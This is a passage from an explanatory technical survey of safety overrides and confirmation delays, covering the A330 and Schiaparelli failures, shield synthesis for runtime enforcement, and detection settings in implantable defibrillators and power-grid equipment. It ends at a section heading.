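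This was the only such accident in over 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 3.6 per 100 million hours. That was within the range the certification guidance allowed for a hazardous event, so the aircraft met its target despite the flaw. The record was good mostly because the units rarely failed in this way. The ATSB counts three known cases in more than 128 million hours of operation. In September 2006, the same unit that later failed in the accident, on the same aircraft, produced false stall warnings for half an hour without affecting the flight path. The accident was the second case. In the third, in December 2008, the crew switched the unit's air data off after 28 seconds.

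They were following a procedure that Airbus had introduced eight days after the accident and had since revised. Airbus also rewrote the software. The new version still averages readings 1 and 2, but it has no 1.2-second hold and compares the three units in additional ways. It also checks for oscillating readings, and if it finds a problem, it rejects the unit's air data for the rest of the flight. A unit that repeatedly fails and recovers can therefore be rejected even if each spike is short. The manufacturer of the units also changed their self-test so that it detects a transmission fault after two consecutive failed checks instead of three.

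Adding a confirmation time to the protection itself would have been a simpler fix. The A330 already had one below 500 feet, where the stall protection acted only after the measured angle had stayed too high for 2 seconds. A false value that lasted 1.8 seconds would not have triggered the protection. However, applying this delay at every altitude would have slowed the response to a real stall, and the other 6° of elevator movement would still have needed a separate fix.

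### Schiaparelli: a real movement and the wrong suspect

The European Space Agency (ESA) sent Schiaparelli to Mars to practise landing for a later mission, but it crashed on 19 October 2016. Unlike Mars Polar Lander, it transmitted data during its descent, so investigators could reconstruct what happened almost second by second. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) summarises the inquiry board's findings.

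Schiaparelli's gyroscopes measured how fast it was turning, and its software added up these measurements to work out which way it was pointing. The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound and made the lander swing, so that it briefly turned faster than the gyroscopes could measure. The unit containing them set a saturation flag to report this. The board found no fault in the unit. Its measurements agreed with those of the accelerometers, so the signal was a real transient.

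While the flag was set, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily in one direction at the highest rate the unit could measure, but the lander was swinging back and forth about 2.5 times a second. Engineers had expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it stayed on for much longer. At an assumed rate of 150° per second, for example, the error would be about 2° after 15 milliseconds and 165° after 1.1 seconds. A swing of that frequency with a peak rate of 150° per second only takes the lander about 10° to either side. The actual error did reach about 165°, so the software calculated that the lander was hanging almost upside down.

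The swinging soon died away, but the error remained because the software kept adding new measurements to a wrong starting point. The radar came on 56 seconds after the parachute was triggered. It measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software converted this into an altitude:

altitude = distance × cos(angle from the vertical).

The cosine of 165° is −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 km became an altitude of about −3.6 km.

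The software checked the radar against the gyroscope unit by comparing changes in altitude and speed. After this check had failed for more than 5 seconds, the software used the radar data anyway, because the designers had reasoned that the lander couldn't land without it. The software was still using the wrong orientation, so the altitude it calculated was still negative.

A negative altitude is below any limit, so the software immediately released the parachute and the back shell. Two seconds later it started the thrusters. It was due to switch them off when the lander's energy, calculated from its altitude and vertical speed, fell below a set value. At an altitude of −3.6 km, the potential energy is about −13,000 joules per kilogram. Even at 150 m/s, the speed at which the lander later hit the ground, its kinetic energy would be only about 11,000 joules per kilogram, so the total was negative.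 The thrusters stopped after 3 seconds, the shortest time the software allowed. Schiaparelli was then about 3.7 km above the surface, and it fell for another 34 seconds.

The software was right to use the radar, because its distances were correct, but wrong to keep using the orientation that turned them into impossible altitudes. The designers had prepared only for a faulty radar, and a timeout can't show which of two conflicting sources is wrong. The radar echoes were evidence that the orientation was wrong, because a radar pointing almost straight up would not have received echoes from the ground.

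Tolker-Nielsen lists four root causes:

1. Engineers underestimated how violently the lander would move when the parachute opened. Their model left out the way a parachute's area pulsates at supersonic speed, which the board thought could explain the fast rotation by itself.
2. The saturation flag lasted too long, and the software handled it badly.
3. The designers did not do enough to detect failures and recover from them, or to ask what would happen if their assumptions were wrong.
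4. The project did not manage its subcontractors and accept their hardware carefully enough. Nobody recorded or measured how long the flag lasted when the gyroscope unit was delivered, and the project believed it was 15 milliseconds.

The board thought that if the flag had really lasted 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded and nobody would have discovered the other three problems. A successful test landing would therefore have been weak evidence that the design was safe.

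The board recommended that future software check whether its results are physically possible. For example, an altitude can't be negative, and it can't drop from 3.7 km to below zero within a second. Detecting an error is not enough if the lander has no other way to land, so the board also asked for backup modes, such as using the radar to estimate the lander's orientation. It believed Schiaparelli could perhaps have landed this way even after the gyroscope error. There would have been time, since the parachute was released 86 seconds after it was triggered. The board also suggested that the next mission's software might ignore the gyroscopes while the parachute opens.

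### Remembering too much and too little

Waiting longer before acting would not have saved Schiaparelli, since its altitude would have been just as negative after 20 seconds as after 5. The A330's designers considered 1.2 seconds the longest safe hold. The three failures had more to do with what information the software kept or discarded than with how long it waited. Mars Polar Lander kept a touchdown signal that it should have discarded. The A330's computers accepted data from unit 1 without accounting for its false reading 1.2 seconds earlier. Schiaparelli's software kept a wrong orientation and, after the timeout, disregarded the failed check that could have exposed the error.

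The extra line in the lander's code clears old evidence in every cycle, while Airbus's new check accumulates evidence about each unit over time. A rule such as "always clear the state" would have worked for the lander but not for the airliner. The designer has to decide how long each stored value remains meaningful and what should clear it.

Comparing different kinds of measurement could have helped in all three cases. Mars Polar Lander could not have touched down while it was 1,500 metres up on its parachute. A sudden 24° rise in the A330's angle of attack did not fit an aircraft flying level, and the ATSB mentions comparing angle of attack with pitch as one check that could have prevented or reduced the problem. But Mars Polar Lander's radar did not work below about 40 metres, so it could not confirm the touchdown itself. Extra checks also make software more complicated and can introduce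 new errors, as the A330's hold did.

The consequences depended largely on whether anyone could undo the override. The Qantas captain regained control after about two seconds, and the aircraft lost 690 feet from 37,000 feet. Schiaparelli could not reattach its parachute. Mars Polar Lander's code switched off its touchdown monitor after stopping the engines, and even with the monitor on, the fall from 40 metres would have left only a few seconds to restart them. An irreversible action normally calls for stronger evidence than a temporary one, but Mars Polar Lander had to stop its engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, which left little time to collect it.

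Each failure happened as the software changed modes: when the lander enabled engine shutdown, when the A330's hold ended, and when Schiaparelli started its final descent. The ATSB recommends examining how different inputs affect each mode, and especially the transitions between modes. It says this would be difficult for a whole flight control system but more reasonable for a small, critical part. The A330's rules were small enough to examine this way. At one reading every 40 milliseconds, 2 seconds contain 50 readings. If each reading from unit 1 is either correct or a spike of fixed size, there are 249,900 patterns with exactly two separate spikes, each lasting one or more readings, and a program could simulate all of them.

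Such a search would have found the A330's flaw, and a much smaller search would have found Mars Polar Lander's. It might have missed Schiaparelli's if the simulation modeled the sensor inaccurately. With a saturation flag that lasted 15 milliseconds, the simulated lander would have misjudged its orientation by a couple of degrees and would probably have landed safely.

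## Shield synthesis: computing an override from a specification, 2000 to 2019

In shield synthesis, software computes an override from a few rules that the system must never break. A program that can check an override against every pattern of readings can also search for an override that has no flaws. Engineers don't have to work out holds and timeouts by hand, as Airbus did for the A330. The computed override works for every pattern of events, as long as the rules are right and the shield's inputs are accurate.

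### From halting a program to correcting it

The idea of enforcing rules on an untrusted program comes from computer security. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, identified exactly which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs, and introduced automata to specify them. An automaton is a set of states with rules for moving between them. The policy "send no messages after reading a private file" needs two states, "has not read" and "has read". Reading the file moves the automaton to "has read". If the program then tries to send a message, the automaton has no permitted move, and the mechanism halts the program.

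According to Basin (2012), Schneider showed that such monitoring can enforce only safety properties, which say that something bad never happens. Liveness properties say that something good eventually happens, for example that every request gets an answer. A monitor can't tell that a program has violated a liveness property, because the good event might still happen.

Halting prevents the harm by stopping the whole program. Jay Ligatti and colleagues proposed edit automata, which can also suppress or insert actions, so they could drop the forbidden message and let the program continue. Yliès Falcone and colleagues proposed holding actions in a buffer and releasing them once they prove safe.

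None of these methods suits a controller that must give an output at every time step. If a monitor halts the software that controls a set of traffic lights, the lights still show something, and drivers still act on it. Holding back a command until it is shown to be safe leaves the lights without one in the meantime. The override must replace a wrong output with a correct one in the same step, without knowing what the sensors will report or what the controller will do next.

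*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) gave the first method for computing such an override. As is usual in runtime assurance, the shield must first ensure safety and then interfere as little as possible. Without the second aim, it could keep all the traffic lights red. The shield should also preserve useful behavior that the rules don't mention, such as the controller's matching of green phases to the traffic.

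### Traffic lights as an automaton

Their example is a crossing between a highway and a farm road. Each road has a light that is red or green, and one input reports whether an emergency vehicle is approaching. The shield enforces three rules:

1. The two lights are never green together.
2. Both lights are red while an emergency vehicle is approaching.
3. Green never passes directly from one road to the other. Both lights must be red for at least one step in between.

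The first two rules concern a single moment, so a shield for them needs no memory. Writing 1 for green and p = 1 for an approaching emergency vehicle, it computes

highway light = highway command and not p;

farm light = farm command and not p and not highway command.

If the controller commands green for both roads, the farm road gets red. The whole shield takes three logic gates.

The third rule depends on the previous output, so the shield needs an automaton. It has three safe states: H (highway green), F (farm road green) and B (both red). From F, the controller may keep the farm road green or turn both lights red, but if an emergency vehicle is coming, it must turn both red. Any other output leads to an error state.

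### Computing the shield as a game

From the automaton, the software computes the shield in four steps.

1. It finds the states from which correct outputs can always prevent an error. It starts from the error state and works backwards, marking every state in which some input leads to a marked state whatever the output is. It repeats this until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the winning region.
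2. It builds a monitor that keeps track of every state the controller could be in if it had given a correct output instead of each wrong one.
3. It sets up a game with two players. In each turn, the environment picks the sensor input and the controller's output, and the shield then picks the final output. The shield loses if the final output leaves the winning region, or if it differs from the controller's output when there has been no recent error.
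4. It solves the game by the same backward search. The result is a winning strategy, which gives a suitable final output for every situation. The software writes this strategy out as a circuit, and that circuit is the shield.

The winning region corresponds to the recoverable region in Simplex. A system outside it may not have broken any rule yet. In an example automaton from Bloem and colleagues, a wrong output leads to a state where the next input alone determines whether an error follows. The shield can change outputs but not inputs, so it has to correct the output before the system reaches that state. For the traffic lights, the winning region contains all three safe states, because turning both lights red is always possible.

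The game treats the controller as part of the environment, so a winning strategy for the shield works against any controller, even a malicious one or one whose supplier keeps the code secret.

The second step handles errors that have more than one possible correction. Suppose the farm road is green and the controller commands green for both roads. A correct controller could have kept the farm road green (F) or turned both lights red (B), so the monitor tracks both possibilities. If the next command is green for the highway only, it fits B but not F, and the shield accepts it. Under this rule, which Bloem and colleagues call "innocent until proved guilty", the monitor counts a second error only if a command fits none of the remaining possibilities.

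### One wrong output and the return of control

They tested the shield on a controller with a bug they had planted. If the last car left the farm road at a particular rare moment, the controller gave the highway a green light without first turning both lights red. The table shows that moment and another correction that also obeys the rules.

| Step | Controller's command | Shield turns both red | Alternative keeps the farm road green |
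|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Farm road green | Farm road green | Farm road green |
| 2 | Highway green (wrong) | Both red | Farm road green |
| 3 | Highway green | Highway green | Both red |
| 4 | Highway green | Highway green | Highway green |

Turning both lights red requires changing one output, and the controller regains control at step 3. Keeping the farm road green only postpones the red phase, so it requires changing a second output. The game solver finds the better correction because it checks what could follow each one.

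The shield guarantees only what the rules require. The third rule requires one step of red between greens. If a step lasts half a second, the shield meets this rule even though cars still on the crossing may have just half a second to clear it.

Handing back control also doesn't correct the controller's internal state. Bloem and colleagues showed this with a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which part of a chip may use a shared connection. No other transfer was allowed to start during a locked burst of four transfers. They introduced a counting error that made the arbiter start its next burst one step too early. The shield blocked the start, but the arbiter's internal state still recorded a burst in progress, so the arbiter started nothing for three more steps, although the connection was free.

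### A second error during recovery

Bloem and colleagues call a shield k-stabilizing if it changes outputs for at most k consecutive steps, counting from the step where the error occurs. The traffic-light shield is 1-stabilizing. The software first looks for a shield with k = 1, then k = 2, and so on. k is the maximum time the shield may interfere, whereas a dwell time in Simplex is the minimum time the fallback must stay in control.

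In the 2015 design, this guarantee held only if errors were far enough apart. After an error, a counter started at k and fell by one at each step. If another error arrived while the counter was above 1, the shield permanently entered a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforced the rules but no longer tried to follow the controller.

Wu, Zeng and Wang (2016) illustrate this in *Synthesizing Runtime Enforcer of Safety Properties Under Burst Error* with a system that has one input and two outputs. The outputs must not both be 1 when the input is 0. The input stays at 0 from step 3 on, and the controller makes two errors in a row.

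| Step | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 10 | 11 (wrong) | 11 (wrong) | 10 | 10 | 00 | 00 |
| 2-stabilizing shield | 10 | 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 |
| Burst-error shield | 10 | 01 | 01 | 10 | 10 | 00 | 00 |

The controller recovers at step 5, but the 2-stabilizing shield keeps outputting 01. On a bus arbiter, a shield in this mode could refuse every request forever and still satisfy the rule that no two parts use the bus at once. The effect is the same as in traditional Simplex, where one override removes the primary controller permanently.

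Bloem and colleagues had assumed that errors were rare, much as the A330's designers had assumed that a unit would not produce many spikes on one flight. For cases where the assumption fails, they described a simple change, restarting the counter after a second error. Wu and colleagues designed their burst-error shield for such cases, and it has no fail-safe mode. After every error, however soon it follows the last, the monitor recomputes which states a correct controller could be in. As soon as a command fits one of those states, the shield must pass it on unchanged.

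They compared the two methods on 27 specifications. The older method's shields could handle bursts of errors for 13 of them. For the other 14, all of which described the bus arbiter, the shields needed one or two error-free steps before they could handle another error.

These bursts are wrong outputs from the controller. Neither kind of shield detects a burst of false sensor readings.

### Computing time and size

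The software computes the shield before the system runs, so even an hour of computing doesn't slow the override. Once built, the circuit corrects an output within the same clock cycle. But the number of sets of states that the monitor may have to track grows exponentially with the number of states in the automaton, reaching about a million for 20 states. The table gives some of Wu and colleagues' results.

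| Rules | States in the rules | k-stabilizing shield | Burst-error shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota fuel control | 23 | 38 states, 0.2 s | 38 states, 0.3 s |
| An event must happen within 512 steps | 515 | 515 states, 509 s | 515 states, 54 s |
| After one event, a second must follow within 12 steps and before a third | 14 | 753 states, 6 s | 27,338 states, 1,415 s |
| Bus arbiter, four rules | 18 | 370 states, 192 s | 1,405 states, 62 s |
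| Bus arbiter, largest set | 588 | 3,278 states, 2,274 s | 7,859 states, 2,272 s |

The size of the rules does not reliably predict the size of the shield. Rules encoded as a 14-state automaton need a burst-error shield with 27,338 states, while rules encoded as a 515-state automaton need a shield with only 515. Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues explain in *Shield synthesis* (2017) that after an error, the shield must track many possible states under some rules and few under others.

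Extra states need little extra memory. Storing one of 7,859 states takes 13 bits, only one more than storing one of 3,278. The logic can grow much faster. For the same kind of 12-step rule, Könighofer and colleagues' shield needed 2,901 gates with a fail-safe mode and 49,840 without one, and the time to compute it rose from 5.4 to 168 seconds. On the bus arbiter, dropping the fail-safe mode less than doubled the computing time in most cases. They concluded that the time saved by keeping the mode did not justify losing the ability to recover from frequent errors.

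Rules that a designer would want to enforce are often simpler than these stress tests. Bloem and colleagues computed the traffic-light shield in a fraction of a second, and the shield used 5 one-bit memory cells and 41 gates.

### When no limit on recovery exists

In 2015, software by Bloem and colleagues failed to find a shield within an hour for three of nine sets of bus-arbiter rules. In 2017, Könighofer and colleagues reported that no k-stabilizing shield exists for any of the three, because however large k is, some controller could keep the shield from handing back control within k steps. But Wu and colleagues had listed a k-stabilizing shield for one of these sets in 2016, so Wu's and Könighofer's groups may have encoded the rules or defined recovery differently.

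Könighofer and colleagues computed admissible shields for these cases instead. When an admissible shield can guarantee recovery, it recovers in the fewest possible steps. When it can't, it picks the correction that allows the fastest recovery if the controller cooperates. The shield enforces the rules in both cases, but a controller that never cooperates may never regain control. Computing the three shields without a fail-safe mode took 66 to 786 seconds.

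This is reasonable for a controller with an occasional bug, since most of its outputs are sensible and one of them will soon let the shield stop interfering. It offers little protection against an attacker who controls the outputs and wants to keep the system in recovery.

Changing as few outputs as possible can also break something the controller was doing correctly. Könighofer and colleagues describe an arbiter that shares out two resources. When a request arrives in a certain state, the arbiter must grant exactly one of them. It repeatedly grants both, so the shield removes one grant each time. If the shield always removes the grant for the first resource, each correction is valid and minimal, but a client waiting for that resource waits forever. Without the shield, the arbiter would have granted it repeatedly.

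To fix this, they add a second winning condition to the game, which requires the final outputs to satisfy the listed liveness properties if the controller does. The shield could do this by alternating between the two grants. It can't enforce a liveness property that the controller fails to satisfy, because it would never reach a moment when it had to step in.

They also moved the shield in front of the primary controller when that controller was a person. In a simulated surveillance mission, the shield disabled unsafe waypoints before an operator chose a drone's next one from a list. One rule required the drone to leave a restricted zone within two time steps. After the drone had spent two steps inside, the shield disabled the waypoints that would have kept it there, leaving two available outside the zone. To explain a disabled choice, the software looked for the smallest set of rules that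 made it unsafe. For combinations of up to four rules, computing the shield and the explanations took at most 12.5 seconds. Some of the same researchers later put shields around programs that learn by trial and error.

### Looking further ahead

All these designs aim to change the controller's outputs as little as possible, but they measure the change differently. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (Pandya and Wakankar, 2020) presents a method that works with different measures. Engineers write logical formulas for the safety rules and for any strict limit on interference, such as never changing more than k outputs in a row. Among the shields that satisfy both, the software picks one that minimises the expected total change over the next H steps.

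The burst-error shield is the case H = 0, which considers only the current step. Suppose the farm road is green, the controller wrongly commands green for both roads, and each step with a changed output counts as one. At H = 0, keeping the farm road green and turning both lights red count the same. If the shield also considers the next step, turning both lights red is better, because the shield can then accept any legal command. If it kept the farm road green, it would have to change the output again if the next command were green for the highway.

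Pandya and Wakankar compared shields by the long-run probability of changing an output and by the longest possible run of changed outputs. The longest run is a worst case that holds for any controller. The probability calculation assumes that every input to the shield is random and independent of the past, which they admit is simplistic. A real controller gives correct outputs most of the time and may make its errors in clusters, so the shield with the lowest calculated probability may not interfere least in practice.

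The early shields also handled only true-or-false signals. To test their method on Toyota's fuel-control rules, Wu and colleagues replaced each condition on a measured quantity with such a signal. A shield can then work out that a speed command must be below 3 m/s, but not whether to send 2.9 or 0. It might even require a speed both below 3 and above 5, because it treats the two conditions as unrelated signals. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to real-valued signals. The problem was still partly open in 2025, when *Runtime Enforcement of CPS against Signal Temporal Logic* argued that existing methods did not suit specifications for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete changes.

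### Rules that hold only on paper

A shield corrects wrong outputs but does not check its inputs. If the emergency-vehicle detector at the crossing misses an ambulance, the shield receives p = 0 and lets a green light through. The output satisfies the second rule for that input, and the proof remains correct, but cross traffic drives in front of the ambulance. If the detector reports an ambulance that isn't there, the shield immediately turns both lights red and keeps them red until the false report ends.

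Engineers can write debouncing into the rules, for instance by requiring red only after three positive reports in a row. The software then computes a shield that follows this rule exactly, including its delay and its failure when the detector drops out every third step, but it can't determine whether three is the right number.

Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues offered a partial solution in *Runtime Enforcement of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). They pointed out that shields correct only the controller's outputs, and designed an enforcer that also corrects its inputs. In each time step, the enforcer corrects the sensor signals, passes them to the controller, and then corrects the controller's output. In a car, for example, if the brake and cruise-control signals arrive together, the enforcer can pass on only the brake signal.

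They applied the method to pacemakers, which stimulate a heart that beats too slowly. The pacemaker senses beats in the heart's upper chambers, the atria, and its lower chambers, the ventricles, and can send a pulse to either. The enforcer sits between the heart and the pacemaker and applies five rules:

1. The pacemaker never stimulates both chambers at once.
2. A ventricular beat or pulse follows each atrial one within a set time.
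3. An atrial beat or pulse follows each ventricular one within a set time.
4. Two ventricular events are never too close together.
5. Two ventricular events are never too far apart.

The rules involve durations, so the automata have clocks that count time steps. If the limit in the second rule is 150 milliseconds and each step lasts 10, the limit is 15 steps. If an atrial beat occurs, no ventricular beat follows and the pacemaker's software has failed, the enforcer has to add the missing pulse before the limit runs out. Pinisetty and colleagues built a prototype and reported that the enforcer added very little running time. They kept the rules to matters of life and death and left everything else, such as adapting the heart rate to exercise, to the pacemaker.

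Editing inputs helps when a false signal breaks a rule. If electrical noise looks like a second ventricular beat just after a real one, it violates the fourth rule, and the enforcer can delete it before it reaches the pacemaker. But the enforcer only checks signals against the rules, so it can't tell whether a beat really happened. A real beat that comes too early breaks the same rule, and the enforcer can delete its signal even though the ventricles have beaten. If a false beat appears at a plausible moment, it breaks no rule, so the enforcer lets it through and the pacemaker withholds its pulse because the ventricles seem to have beaten.

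An attacker could also exploit this by sending false signals that follow the rules. The enforcer would still block cruder attacks, such as commands to pace the heart dangerously fast. *Securing implantable medical devices with runtime enforcement hardware* (2019) therefore presents enforcement as a way to ensure a safe minimum of service, whereas earlier monitors only raised a warning, which might come too late. The designers built custom hardware for individual patients and verified it with a model checker, a program that examines every state a design can reach.

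## What waiting and tripping cost: defibrillators and power grids, 2012 to 2026

Software that computes a shield can't determine the confirmation time, but doctors and power engineers have evidence from real hazards on how long to wait. In two large trials, researchers randomly assigned different waiting times to implanted defibrillators and compared treatments, faints and deaths. Power grids have had no such trial, but three disconnections between 2016 and 2024 were large enough for official investigators to reconstruct the effects of the protection settings.

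### How a defibrillator decides to act

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) sits under a patient's skin, with a wire into the heart, and measures the time between beats to detect two dangerous rhythms in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. In ventricular tachycardia they beat too fast, and in ventricular fibrillation they quiver without pumping blood. The ICD can override the heart's rhythm with a short burst of pacing or a strong shock.

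*Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* explains that the first condition for treatment is a heart rate above a programmed threshold for a programmed duration. The duration is set in seconds or as a count of short intervals between beats, such as 18 of the last 24. *State of the art of ICD programming* describes studies that used 12 of 16, 18 of 24 and 30 of 40. All three settings require three-quarters of the intervals to be short, so they tolerate missed beats equally well and differ only in how long the device waits. At 200 beats per minute, an interval lasts 0.3 seconds and the shortest possible waits are 3.6, 5.4 and 9 seconds. At 250 beats per minute, they fall to 2.9, 4.3 and 7.2 seconds, so a device that counts intervals waits less when the rhythm is faster.

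A needless ICD treatment is called inappropriate if the patient had no potentially life-threatening ventricular rhythm, and unnecessary if the patient had one but it would have stopped by itself. In an earlier trial, MADIT II, fast rhythms from the heart's upper chambers caused more than 80% of inappropriate shocks, according to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*. In such cases the ICD can measure the rate correctly and still misclassify the rhythm. Waiting longer then helps only if the rhythm slows or stops in the meantime.

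*Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* recounts that doctors once thought ICDs had to act quickly and at fairly low heart rates to prevent sudden death, so they accepted more inappropriate shocks. Part of the evidence against this view was that 34% of fast tachycardias in one group of the PainFREE Rx II trial ended while the ICD was charging for a shock, which took a median of 3.3 seconds. In MADIT II, inappropriate shocks were also associated with twice the risk of death. This association can't show that shocks kill, because sicker patients may have both more shocks and more deaths, a problem that a randomised trial avoids.

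### Two randomised trials

MADIT-RIT, published in 2012, randomly assigned 1,500 patients to ICDs with conventional settings, a higher rate threshold, or longer delays. The table shows how long the ICDs in the two experimental groups waited before treating.

| Heart rate (beats per minute) | High-rate group | Delayed group |
|---|---|---|
| 170–199 | No treatment | 60 s |
| 200–249 | 2.5 s | 12 s |
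| 250 or more | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |

In the delayed group, the defibrillator waits less time when the rhythm is faster, just as the robot vehicle has less time to confirm an obstacle at higher speeds. The delay is 60 seconds (180 beats) at 180 beats per minute and 2.5 seconds (about ten beats) at 250 beats per minute.

Both experimental approaches did better than conventional settings. *Optimal Strategies* gives a hazard ratio of 0.21 for inappropriate treatment, so the risk at any given time was about a fifth of that under conventional settings, and 0.45 for death from any cause. The review doesn't assign these ratios to one group, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from longer delays and how much from the higher rate threshold.

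ADVANCE III (2013) better isolated the effect of waiting, because it compared a count of 18 out of 24 with a count of 30 out of 40. The longer count adds at least 3.6 seconds at 200 beats per minute. Patients with the longer count had fewer inappropriate shocks and no increased risk of fainting.

The effect on shocks for genuine ventricular rhythms is less certain. *Safety and Efficacy of an Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator (ICD)* summarises a later analysis of about 300 women and 1,600 men from ADVANCE III. The hazard ratio for such shocks was 0.46 for women and 0.83 for men, but both confidence intervals included 1, so the longer count may have made no difference. For patients with single-chamber ICDs, *Intriguing Developments in Cardiac Mapping, Defibrillation, and Pacing* reports 30% fewer hospitalisations and 50% fewer deaths. These patients made up less than a third of the trial,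 so this is weaker evidence than a result from the whole trial.

*Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* describes three randomised trials in which longer detection reduced unnecessary treatment without making patients less safe. Meta-analyses of these trials found fewer deaths and no measurable increase in fainting, which had seemed to be the main danger of the extra seconds of waiting.

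### What longer detection risks

Waiting can still harm individual patients. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* cites case reports of patients whose slow ventricular tachycardia went undiagnosed and led to heart failure, respiratory failure or acute liver failure, but case reports can't show how often this happens. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose ICDs treated only rhythms above 220 beats per minute. About 1.9% had symptoms from untreated rhythms between 170 and 220, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the settings. But the registry had no randomised comparison group, and doctors may have chosen these settings for patients who were likely to do well with them.

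Doctors changed their settings after the trials. A Japanese registry study, *Cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator in non‐ischemic and ischemic patients*, had generally used a fibrillation threshold of 185–200 beats per minute and a tachycardia threshold of 150–170. After MADIT-RIT, the recommended fibrillation threshold was 200–250, with pacing and a shock. The recommended tachycardia threshold was 170, with either a 60-second wait before treatment or recording only. *Comparable Efficacy in Ischemic and Non-Ischemic ICD Recipients* describes a programme that drew on both trials, using the MADIT-RIT delays and the 30-of-40 count. It also recorded rhythms above 150 beats per minute without treating them, which helps doctors notice slow tachycardias.

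With modern settings, about 7% of patients receive an inappropriate shock within four years, according to *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*. The paper proposes asking patients to confirm through a phone app whether they need treatment. Heart rate is an imperfect guide to whether someone is about to faint, so a reply from a patient who is still conscious would provide new evidence, while ten more fast beats may add very little.

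### Solar inverters and a false frequency

Power-grid equipment also has to distinguish brief disturbances from lasting ones. North American grids run at 60 cycles per second (60 Hz), and many devices disconnect if the frequency or voltage leaves its normal range. An inverter, which converts a solar panel's direct current into alternating current for the grid, contains a monitor that triggers this disconnection.

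On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in southern California caused 15 short circuits on major power lines. The grid's protection isolated each fault normally, but after one that lasted only about 42 milliseconds, solar plants stopped supplying nearly 1,200 megawatts (MW). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid. Its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) traced about 700 MW of the loss to a false frequency measurement.

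The inverters were set to disconnect within 10 milliseconds if the frequency was 57 Hz or lower. One cycle at 60 Hz takes 16.7 milliseconds, so the decision took less than a cycle. A short circuit can suddenly shift the voltage wave in time. If a simple meter timed one cycle and a shift made it 0.88 milliseconds longer, the meter would calculate

1 / (0.01667 + 0.00088) ≈ 57 Hz,

although the generators had hardly slowed down. The real frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. The inverters estimated frequency in a more complicated way than this meter, but when manufacturers replayed recordings of the fault, one model again calculated a frequency close to 57 Hz.

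The inverters lacked the delay that could have prevented this because manufacturers had misunderstood a NERC standard. It listed "instantaneous trip" for frequencies of 57 Hz or lower in the western grid, and manufacturers thought this meant that inverters had to disconnect at once. NERC recommended considering a revision to make clear that inverters were allowed, but not required, to do so. The manufacturer of the affected inverters agreed to make them wait 5 seconds at low frequency, 120 times as long as the fault, and 2 seconds at high frequency before disconnecting. It also agreed to shorten the wait before restarting from about five minutes to 150 seconds.

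This delay addressed only one cause. About 450 MW more was lost because inverters temporarily stopped supplying current when the voltage fell below 90% of normal, then took about two minutes to return to full output. NERC recommended limiting that recovery to five seconds, but one manufacturer said 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to keep supplying current throughout a dip. Solar and wind power losses after ordinary faults continued. WECC, which is responsible for reliability on the western grid, describes four such losses in 2024, the largest 1,046 MW, in *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*.

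### Wind farms with a limit on voltage dips

Six weeks after the Blue Cut fire, tornadoes damaged three transmission lines in South Australia. The grid's voltage dipped briefly six times in about 90 seconds. The wind turbines could survive each dip, but many had a counter that reduced their output or disconnected them after too many dips in two minutes. The table's figures come from *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the final report by the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO).

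| Wind farms | Dips allowed in 2 minutes | Output before the losses | Output 7 seconds later | Limit after the blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallett, Hallett Hill, North Brown Hill, The Bluff, Clements Gap | 2 | 226 MW | 28 MW | 6 at some, 15–19 at others |
| Hornsdale, Snowtown North, Snowtown South | 5 | 191 MW | 0 MW | 20 |
| Waterloo | 10 | 97 MW | 71 MW, still running | 10 |

A ninth wind farm lost about 65 MW for a different reason. Its turbines stopped supplying power during each dip and recovered slowly. The nine farms lost 456 MW in total, a quarter of the state's demand. Strong wind accounted for only about 35 MW of that.

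Power from neighbouring Victoria immediately replaced the lost output, but this overloaded the main connection between the two states. Less than a second after the last wind farms dropped out, a protection system disconnected the link, cutting off another 900 MW. The frequency then collapsed, and about 850,000 customers lost power. AEMO's simulations indicate that South Australia would have stayed connected to Victoria if the wind farms had kept running.

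The dip counters had a legitimate purpose, because repeated dips strain a turbine's drive train and tower and heat the resistors that absorb surplus energy. AGL, which ran some of the wind farms, responded that these farms had performed as designed and in line with their licences. AEMO likewise found that the turbines rode through every dip until they reached their limits. But AEMO hadn't known about the limits, because the owners' simulation models left them out and nobody had reported such a failure before.

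After the blackout, the owners said they could raise the limits somewhat without damaging the turbines. The new settings were in place on 3 March 2017, when three severe faults occurred within two seconds, and all the running wind farms in the table's first row stayed connected. AEMO thinks some or all of their turbines would probably have disconnected under the old settings. A higher limit can still be too low. Some other farms could withstand ten dips in 30 minutes, but the transmission network had once recorded 11 faults in that time. AEMO considered it unlikely that all 11 would affect every farm, because the farms are far apart.

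The blackout also shows why a long delay isn't right for every monitor on a grid. South Australia had a system that disconnected some customers when the frequency fell, to keep the power on for the rest. It needed 150–250 milliseconds to act, and the frequency fell too fast for it to work. AEMO doubts that the system would have saved the grid even in a slower collapse, but a five-second delay like the one for California's inverters would have made it useless.

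### Data centres that disconnected after three dips

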